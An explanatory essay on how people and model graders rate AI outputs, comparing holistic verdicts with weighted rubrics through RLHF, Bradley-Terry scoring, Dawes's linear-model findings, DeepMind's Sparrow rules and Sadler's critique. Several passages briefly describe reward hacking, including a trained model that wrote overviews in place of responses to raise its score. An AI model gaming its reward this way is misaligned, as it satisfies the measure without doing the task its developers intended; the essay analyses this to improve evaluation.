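# Holistic Judgment and Explicit Rubrics in Human Rating of AI Outputs

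## Two ways of rating an AI's answer

Companies and researchers that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ask people to rate what the models write. These raters may be crowdworkers or experts such as doctors and lawyers. They generally work in one of two ways. Some give a holistic judgment, which is one overall verdict on an output ("this answer is better") without separate marks for its parts. Others score the output against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "states the correct dose". The criteria often carry different weights. An AI model, called a model grader, can also do the judging in place of a person. Papers also call it an autorater, an LLM judge or a verifier.

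The two methods do not always favor the same answer. Developers use these ratings to train models, rank them and judge how harmful their outputs are, so when the methods disagree, the choice between them can change how a model behaves.

### Where the ratings go

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the model in three steps.

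1. Labelers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained the model GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked them from best to worst. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model: a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, a prediction of how highly the labelers would place that answer.
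3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the main model toward whatever scored well. A penalty held it close to its starting point, because a model that pursues the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

No person labels anything in the last step, so the labelers' preferences affect the finished system only through the reward model's predictions. The method worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But reward models were slightly less accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers whose choices they hadn't been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of those four groups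 72.4% of the time and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

Rubrics can also be used for training, without the need for a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total is the training score.

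People also use ratings to measure finished models. For the benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each occupation rank unlabeled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Rating takes much less effort on the public website Arena, where visitors read two answers from different models and click on the better one.

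Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful output from a model, also requires someone to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), human reviewers read the conversations and rated on a five-point scale how successfully the attacker had got the assistant to say something bad. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) instead describes a side-by-side comparison. Twenty-five people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks, then rated which of two unnamed models gave the safer reply. They rated the newer model safer 65.1% of the time.

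In published research, though, people now do only a small part of this work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 17.1% used human annotation, 51.3% used safety classifiers (models built to flag harmful text), and 46.1% used general language models as judges. Many papers used more than one of these methods.

### Three separate choices

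Anyone who sets up a rating exercise has to decide whether to ask for an overall verdict or a judgment on each criterion, whether the rater compares two outputs or scores one, and whether the rater is a human or a model. These choices are independent, but discussions of "preferences versus rubrics" tend to conflate them.

Holistic judgment and pairwise comparison are the two terms most often confused. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, by whatever method. A teacher who reads an essay and gives it seven out of ten has judged holistically without comparing it to another essay. A rater who scores two answers on the same checklist and picks the one that meets more of the criteria has made a pairwise comparison using explicit criteria.

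InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers against each other, gave individual answers an overall quality score from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an answer made up facts or contained violent content. Ouyang and colleagues had at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they replaced that question with narrower criteria because it took too much guessing about how someone might use the text.

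| | Scoring one output | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict** | Quality from 1 to 7 in Ouyang and colleagues (human raters) | Experts' rankings of work in Patwardhan and colleagues (human raters) |
| **By criterion** | Weighted checklist in Mahmoud and colleagues (model graders) | Two answers taken through one checklist, with the better total winning (human raters or model graders) |

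The vocabulary is also confusing, because education researchers use the term "holistic rubric", which *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. With a holistic rubric, the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one score; with an analytic rubric, the rater scores each criterion separately. Raters apply both kinds to one essay at a time. Holistic raters may well have written guidance, then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that labelers in commercial RLHF projects work from long instructions with many corner cases and priorities. Their judgments are still holistic as long as they do not mark the items one by one.

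Most experiments that compare the two methods change both whether raters use a rubric and whether they compare answers or score them one at a time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each document alone against an expert-written rubric. On others, they saw two documents and picked the one they preferred, without a rubric. Their choices recovered the intended order of quality far better than the rubric scores did, but the design cannot show how much of the difference came from comparing documents and how much from working without the rubric.

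A few studies test these choices separately. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared pairwise judgments made with and without a rubric. Two human experts judging pairs of AI-built web pages without a rubric agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a hand-written rubric, two annotators agreed on 92% of 50 pairs. The samples are small, and most of the gap came from ties. On pairs where neither rater declared a tie, agreement was 91.3% without the rubric and 95.5% with it.

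With model graders, Li and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the criteria and varying the comparison. The graders used the same written quality scales on either one page at a time or two pages together, and they matched the human experts' preferences over 8 percentage points more often when they saw both pages. Removing the criteria made little difference to graders that compared two pages. For graders that scored one page at a time, a yes-or-no rubric worked much better than five-point scales. *MENLO* (2025), which had model graders judge how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, reports a similar pattern. A detailed rubric improved pairwise verdicts by only about one percentage point, a smaller gain than for answers scored singly. A model grader seems to need something to compare an answer with, which can be either a second answer or a list of criteria. However, the experts who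 judged the web pages also compared them in pairs, which may have given an advantage to graders that worked the same way.

The two can also be combined. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study of US law exams in which a model that was given the rubric and compared answers in pairs matched ordinary rubric grading of single answers.

Comparing answers is more accurate here, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of scores. Comparing every pair in a group of k answers takes k(k−1)/2 comparisons, while scoring takes k scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the figures for a training run that samples four answers per prompt, which needs six comparisons or four scores. With sixteen answers, it would need 120 comparisons or 16 scores. Scoring by rubric also records which criteria each answer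 failed.

The rater can be a person or an AI model. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But average agreement can hide errors that no human would make. When Li and colleagues reversed the order in which they showed GPT-4.1 two web pages, its verdict stayed the same in only 83% of cases. Results about model graders are therefore weak evidence about human raters, and vice versa. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as Lambert notes, nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much of the preference data behind them comes from people and how much from other AI models.

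### Turning verdicts into scores

Pairwise comparison produces a heap of verdicts of the form "this one over that one". Training and ranking need numbers. The usual way to get them is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one output to the other. If a and b are the scores of two outputs, then

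P(a beats b) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1.1 means that raters choose the leader about three times in four, and a lead of 2.2 about nine times in ten. To fit the model, one works backward and looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 75 of 100 raters pick answer B over answer A, B's score comes out about 1.1 above A's.

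A reward model uses the same formula. It computes each answer's score from the text instead of storing a separate score for each one, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Training adjusts the model so that, as far as possible, the answer the labeler chose gets the higher score. Ranking several answers supplies many pairs at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

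Only the difference between scores is meaningful. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions, and no particular score marks an answer as good. If both answers in a comparison are dangerous, one of them still wins. The formula also places all outputs on a single scale, so it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that preferences over complex outputs can be circular in this way. The strength of a preference is usually lost too. Some interfaces ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won.

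A rubric score needs no second answer. Mahmoud and colleagues use a common form of it, in which criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Every weight counts here without its minus sign, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

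Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot whether it is all right to take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is three sentences long. Answer B fills a page. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can weaken the tablets' effect | +5 | met: 5 | met: 5 |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist | +3 | met: 3 | met: 3 |
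| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | +2 | not met: 0 | met: 2 |
| Tells the user to stop the tablets | −4 | avoided: 4 | avoided: 4 |
| **Score** | | **12/14 = 0.86** | **14/14 = 1.00** |

Answer B also claims that the two drugs cannot affect each other if the user takes them two hours apart. This is false, but no criterion covers it, so B wins with full marks under the rubric. A doctor who reads both answers as a whole picks A, because a patient who believes the claim could go on taking ibuprofen for weeks while the tablets work less well. A lay rater who does not know the claim is false picks B because it is longer and looks more thorough.

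Two of these three verdicts are holistic, and they contradict each other. The doctor and the lay rater differ in their knowledge of the subject, which neither method fully supplies. The rubric does give lay raters some expert knowledge. A lay rater using the list would at least check for the kidney risk.

One could repair the rubric by adding a fifth criterion with a weight of −5 for claiming that spacing the doses removes the problem. A would then score 17/19 (0.89) and B would fall to 14/19 (0.74). But whoever wrote the rubric would have had to foresee that particular mistake. A broader criterion, "makes a false medical claim", would catch more mistakes, but only if the grader could recognize them, which again takes the doctor's knowledge. Under the original four criteria, even a blank page scores 4/14, because it avoids telling the user to stop the tablets. In training, such gaps can lead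 to reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

### Agreement and correctness

Researchers judge a rating method by its reliability and its validity. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree when rating the same output. Validity is how well a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure.

Reliability is easier to check than validity because it takes only a second rater. The labelers on InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, and statistics such as kappa correct for this chance agreement. Checking validity requires an independent standard of what a good answer is. That standard is easy to find for an arithmetic problem, but for a legal memo or health advice it may be only the opinion of better-informed people.

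Suppose ten lay raters compare the two ibuprofen answers and all pick B. Their reliability is perfect, even though they are all wrong. Ten graders who apply the four-item rubric correctly would also all put B first. If the doctor joins the lay panel, agreement falls and the panel looks less reliable, even though the doctor's vote is the only one that reflects the medical facts. Researchers who settle disagreements by majority would discard that vote.

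Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they respond to the same surface features, and this may have happened in their own study. The stronger legal documents tended to be longer, so the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had rewritten the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. If extra length helps a document as much as shortness hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the stronger documents was associated with length. This does not prove bias, since a legal analysis may be longer because it covers more edge cases. But experienced professionals may be more like the lay rater in the example than one would expect.

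An annotator's expertise also covers only some subjects. In a study by Wan and colleagues, one author labeled 1,040 model responses as harmful or harmless under a written guideline. The team noted that an annotator who can program can tell whether harmful code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Whether a rating is valid depends on what it is for. If a company wants to know which answer its users will like, ten lay votes for B are a good measurement. They mislead only if someone takes them as evidence that B is safe to follow. Ouyang and colleagues changed what counted as a better answer between training and testing. They put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

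## The case for written criteria

Supporters of rubrics argue that anyone can inspect a written standard, dispute an item and propose a better one, and that every rater works from the same text. Raters with a list also have to check every point, including any they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a pharmacist thinks the ibuprofen rubric gives too little weight to kidney risk, which carries 2 of its 14 points. The rubric's author can raise that weight and recalculate the scores of all the answers already marked. If the raters had only picked the better of two answers, the pharmacist would have nothing specific to dispute.

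Openness matters especially when a decision costs someone money. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes recalls proposing that the University of Oregon use a point system, with explicit measures of merit and need, to decide which departments should lose fellowships. He was told that nobody can systematize human judgment. Six months later the fellowship committee adopted such a system because it realized that cutting fellowships by intuition was politically and ethically impossible.

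A standard that everyone can read may still be a bad one. Supporters of written criteria also need evidence that scoring the parts of a case separately and adding up the scores gives better results than an expert's overall verdict.

### Formulas and experts

The oldest evidence of this kind comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. A typical task was to use test scores and grades to predict how well graduate students would do. The formulas generally did better, and later studies mostly agreed. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, published in 2000, that covered 136 studies from many fields. The experts did better in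 no more than 5% of them, and the rest include ties as well as wins for the formulas.

Most of these formulas were linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, much as a rubric does. Researchers usually chose the weights that best fitted past cases. Dawes showed that much cruder weights also beat human judges. The table gives the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

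| Human judges and their task | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinical psychologists: neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 80 graduate students in Illinois: other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 graduate students in Oregon: the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
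| Oregon admissions committee: professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did best in the first row, where researchers had data on 861 patients. They did worse than equal weights when they were fitted to data from only about 100 students. The committee's figure is less certain than the others because it comes from just 23 students.

Dawes argues that a formula can beat the experts who supplied its inputs because experts are good at choosing which facts matter and at judging each fact, but bad at combining them. Their judgments shift with the context and with irrelevant details, whereas a formula combines the same facts in the same way every time. The column for formulas that copy the judges shows the effect of this consistency. Researchers worked out how much weight each judge seemed to give each fact, then applied those weights mechanically.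 On average, these formulas predicted better than the judges.

But the judges' weights weren't especially good. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. On average, these did about as well as the weights copied from the judges, or better. The experts contributed their knowledge of which facts to consider and in which direction each should count.

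The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank cases alike. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Adding facts together also helps in itself, because the errors in them partly cancel out. Suppose there are k facts on the same scale, which on average correlate with the outcome at r and with each other at s. Their unweighted sum then correlates with the outcome at

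r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)s))

If three facts each correlate with the outcome at 0.3 and with each other at 0.2, their total correlates with the outcome at 0.44.

A 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes describes, comes closest to comparing a rubric with holistic judgment. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded separate features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived before they died, as all of them did. A formula that used the features recorded by the same doctors did predict survival, but it had an advantage over the doctors because its weights came from the survival data.

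### When there is no outcome to predict

Researchers can look up survival times and grades, but open-ended writing usually has no such outcome. One can therefore object that these studies provide little evidence about it.

Dawes considers a version of this problem in which a university wants to admit students who will go on to fulfilling careers, but has no precise definition of that and would have to wait decades to measure it. The university does have some idea of which qualities help, so Dawes suggests adding up measures of those qualities instead of relying on an overall impression. This is reasonable, but it extrapolates from cases with a measurable outcome, and without such an outcome nobody can check directly whether it works.

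Some of the outcomes in the original studies were themselves opinions. The Oregon formula counted as accurate when it matched the overall ratings of professors who had come to know the students. An AI developer could test a rubric the same way, against the verdicts of experts with more time or information than ordinary raters, but holistic judgment would then be the standard for judging the rubric.

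The research also does not address facts that the formula leaves out. Dawes found no study in which experts beat a formula when both used the same facts in coded form. The doctor in the ibuprofen example, by contrast, caught an error that the rubric did not cover.

Explicit scoring can still help people who disagree about what they want, by separating questions of value from questions of fact. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts for support. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on how well it stopped an attacker, how likely it was to injure seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The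 policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the police's existing one and was less likely to injure, and all parties accepted it. The method worked partly because three measurable properties covered most of what people cared about, whereas a written answer can be good or bad in many more ways.

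### One rule at a time

DeepMind tried a similar division of labor with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split the goal of a helpful, correct and harmless chatbot into 23 short rules, including bans on threats and on financial advice. A human rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it did. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule.

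Sparrow's researchers kept holistic judgment for helpfulness. Raters picked the best of several replies, a second reward model learned to predict their choices, and Sparrow's training combined the two kinds of score. When the researchers trained a version on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much better than the original chatbot's, but it broke the rules more often. Many of the raters who chose the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them.

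People trying to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. It resisted these attempts better than the original chatbot on most rules, but not on those about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on those rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules worked better than one general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations with the original chatbot. In about half, raters tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Raters with a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break that rule. The difference was notable for financial advice, which the other raters seldom thought of, even though their instructions listed it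 as an example of harm. Listing a criterion in the instructions may not be enough to direct a rater's attention to it, and the rater may have to deal with it separately.

Specific rules also made raters agree more. New raters judged the same conversations against all the rules, with two raters for each rule. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general rule.

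The reward model benefited too. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it identified the violation 85% of the time when it evaluated each rule separately. A classifier that gave a single safety verdict did so 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. But both models learned from the same rule-by-rule labels and also differed in design, so this comparison is weak evidence about which kind of human rating is better.

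The general rule helped raters find harms that no specific rule covered, such as some kinds of misinformation. They found such harms in at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which they looked for any kind of harm. A longer list of rules would cover more of these harms but would take more work to apply. Glaese and colleagues had each rater check at most five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue.

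Glaese and colleagues also hoped that written rules would give users and affected groups a say in how chatbots speak, although the researchers wrote Sparrow's rules themselves, in consultation with legal and other experts. Because raters judge each rule separately, a developer can later change how much a rule counts without collecting new ratings. Glaese and colleagues warn that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so it matters who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them.

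### Criteria as training rewards

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation, whereas the training setup that Mahmoud and colleagues study has a separate rubric for each prompt. In newer methods of this kind, AI models usually write the criteria as well as apply them. These methods extend the training that developers already use for mathematics and programming, in which a computer checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that such a reward amounts to a rubric with a single criterion. Longer rubrics can be useful even where a computer can check the answer, because a right answer may rest on bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize such reasoning in mathematics.

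Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Other AI models wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The two most heavily weighted criteria require the formula and the lower dose. Others cover the steps of the calculation and the reason for giving only part of the full amount.

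The main baseline used the same model grader, GPT-4o-mini, but had it give each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The relative gain from training with rubrics was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench may favor a model trained with rubrics because it also scores answers by rubric. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this bias, and the gain there was much smaller.

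In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on part of HealthBench, tested on another part, and varied what the grader could see.

| What the model grader saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by an AI model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
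| A rubric by an AI model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points, but a reference answer without a rubric raised it by almost 8. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the grader expert information, and a smaller part from turning it into a list. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than the reference answer, but the two scores differ by only 0.3 points.

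Some of their other results resemble Dawes's, in that having the right criteria mattered more than weighting them precisely. A generic rubric, which asked whether every answer was correct, complete, concise and useful, did worse than rubrics for individual questions. Telling the grader how important each criterion was made little difference: the trained model scored 37.2% with these labels and 38.8% without them. Dropping all but the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

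*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with a reward model, which Gunjal and colleagues had not done. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, they gave an AI model several answers of varying quality, and it wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored two new answers on every criterion. Where a computer program could check a criterion exactly, such as whether a required word appeared, its result counted as well. The answer with the higher weighted total was preferred, and they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these preferences. For the baselines, they kept the training method but chose the preferred answers in other ways.

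| How the researchers chose the preferred answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork (reward model) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Model grader, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Model grader, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
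| Model grader, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. But three of them, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, test whether a model meets explicit requirements, which is what training on the checklists taught it to do. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure how often its answers to more general requests beat another model's. Skywork did slightly better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result. Skywork also predicted annotators' preferences more accurately. On safety questions it was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the checklists.

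The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because the same grader worked with nearly the same instructions, with and without a checklist. Without the checklist, training made the model slightly worse on every test. The grader's scores on one task, translating a greeting into Spanish, suggest why. It gave 100 points each to a correct translation and a garbled mix of several languages. With a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled one 0.

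Model graders applied the criteria in both studies, so the results do not show how human raters would do with them. Viswanathan and colleagues had their grader score each criterion 25 times and averaged the results, which would be impractical with people. Rubrics may also help some graders more than others. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the weakest grader gained most from rubrics. The model trained with that grader scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, while the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader scored 27.9% and 25.3%. Human experts, who already know what to look for, might gain less than lay raters, but neither study tested this.

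Written criteria make some training problems easier to fix. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently a case of reward hacking. They dealt with this by making a direct answer a requirement on every checklist. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader read the whole rubric and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. Results were weaker when the grader marked each criterion separately and a fixed formula added up the weights, although only this version shows exactly how an answer earned its score. Dawes had found the opposite for human judges, who did worse than a formula at combining the facts.

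## The case for overall judgment

Dawes trusted experts to pick out the facts that matter but not to combine them. Defenders of holistic judgment think combining them is the expert's main skill. They argue that quality belongs to a piece of work as a whole. A legal memo can consist of sound paragraphs and still give the client no usable advice, and an essay with obvious flaws can be the best in the class. Experts often recognize the quality of the whole before they can explain it. A rater who gives an overall verdict can also count a fault that nobody thought to list, as the doctor did in the ibuprofen example.

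### Knowing more than one can say

Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where he argued that skilled people follow rules they do not know. He later summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists who start to fall to one side, for example, steer toward that side. Physicists can calculate how sharply they need to turn at a given speed, but hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought that wine tasters and medical diagnosticians have the same kind of knowledge, which novices learn from an expert's example rather than from a manual.

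Polanyi also distinguished between what people attend to and what they rely on. Pianists rely on their fingers while attending to the music, and if they start watching their fingers, they may have to stop playing. If rating works the same way, a rubric could do harm even when every item on it is right, because it draws the rater's attention from the work as a whole to its parts.

These examples show that people can do things they can't explain, but not that an expert's unexplained verdict is correct. Cyclists notice their mistakes immediately, and diagnosticians often find out later what the patient had, but a lawyer who ranks two memos may never learn which one would have served the client better. Many of the experts in Meehl's and Dawes's studies presumably had tacit knowledge too, and simple formulas still beat them. Tacit knowledge could make an overall verdict better than a checklist,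 but researchers have to measure whether it does.

### Why comparing is easier than scoring

A separate argument comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Yang and colleagues credit him with the observation that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing on its own. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) provides a model of what happens when people compare. The same object makes a slightly different impression each time, and these impressions scatter around an average in a bell curve. A person prefers A to B when A happens to make the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions then has a spread (standard deviation) of

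√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the separate impressions and r is the correlation between them.

Comparing two answers side by side can help because a rater's impressions of them are correlated. Suppose a strict rater scores answer A and a lenient one scores answer B. B may score higher just because its rater was lenient. If the strict rater judges both, the strictness lowers both impressions and cancels out. Say that A is one unit better than B and that each impression has a standard deviation of one unit. If the impressions are uncorrelated, A wins 76% of the time. This rises to 84% with a correlation of 0.5 and 94% with a correlation of 0.8. The Bradley-Terry model works in much the same way but uses a slightly different curve.

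This argument supports comparing answers, but not holistic judgment in particular, since a rater who applies the same checklist to both answers gets the same benefit. Comparison also cancels only errors that affect both answers. A lay rater who believes the false claim about ibuprofen will believe it just as firmly when another answer is shown beside it.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

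The fullest criticism of rubrics comes from university teaching. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) considers student work that has no single right answer, such as essays and designs. He argues that even if markers made no mistakes, scoring by criteria would often produce a different grade from judging the work as a whole, and that the holistic grade would be more accurate.

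Sadler started from patterns he had noticed in grading and discussed with other academics. Markers sometimes find a work brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. They tend to trust the overall impression, and many quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. Sadler needed only to show that this happens, so he didn't measure how often it does, but someone choosing a rating method for thousands of AI outputs would want to know.

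He blames the lists of criteria, not the markers. One of his premises is that criteria overlap. "Coherence" and "structure" seem distinct, but a marker who has scored one may find little left to assess under the other, in which case the total counts the same quality twice.

This is plausible, but overlap does limited harm to the grade. Suppose three criteria each correlate with true quality at 0.3. By the formula in the previous section, their total correlates with quality at 0.44 if the criteria correlate with each other at 0.2, and at 0.32 if they correlate with each other at 0.8. The overlapping list wastes effort but still does slightly better than a single criterion. Sadler accepts that a scheme can produce a grade without fully distinct criteria. Overlap matters more for feedback, since students who improve one quality may change their scores on several others. It is less of a problem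 for narrow factual criteria such as "mentions the risk to the kidneys" and "tells the user to ask a pharmacist", which are easy to tell apart.

Another premise is that a criterion's importance depends on the work. A typical rubric applies the same weights to every piece of work and adds up the points, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Sadler argues that experts don't always judge this way. An essay that barely addresses the question should get no credit for its polished presentation, while one exceptional quality may outweigh several shortcomings. Criteria can also matter in combination. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a simple total doesn't account for interactions within any of them.

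The ibuprofen rubric has this problem. An answer C that contained all the recommended information but also told the user to stop taking the blood-pressure tablets would score 10/14, or 0.71. An answer D that said only that ibuprofen can weaken the tablets' effect would score 9/14, or 0.64. The dangerous answer scores higher because its useful facts make up for its bad advice. Dawes's finding that different weights rank most cases alike offers little reassurance here, because it concerns averages over many cases and not the rare answer with one disastrous fault.

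This objection applies to adding up points, but a rubric can use other rules. Sadler himself describes rules that require a work to reach a minimum on every criterion, or to excel on a particular one, to earn a grade. The ibuprofen rubric could include a rule that any answer telling the user to stop the tablets fails. Sadler doubts that more elaborate rules would solve the problem in general, because they would need to be very sophisticated to match the way experts combine criteria.

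Sadler's remaining premise is that new criteria emerge during reading. Published lists for grading essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists, and he says the collection could have been longer. Any list of manageable length therefore leaves most of them out, and markers may discover only while reading that a missing one is crucial. Some criteria can't be listed at all because nobody has found words for them, a point for which Sadler relies on Polanyi.

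Sadler proposes testing whether a list of criteria covers enough by looking for excellent works that do not excel on every criterion, and for works that do well on every criterion but are not very good. The ibuprofen rubric fails this test because answer B gets full marks despite its false claim.

This seems the strongest of his premises, though AI developers have a remedy. They can add a criterion after reading the answers and score every answer again, which teachers can't fairly do once they have told students how they will grade an essay. The remedy works only for criteria that someone can state. Holistic rating also carries a risk, because raters who bring in a new criterion whenever an answer seems to call for it may be rationalizing a preference they already had.

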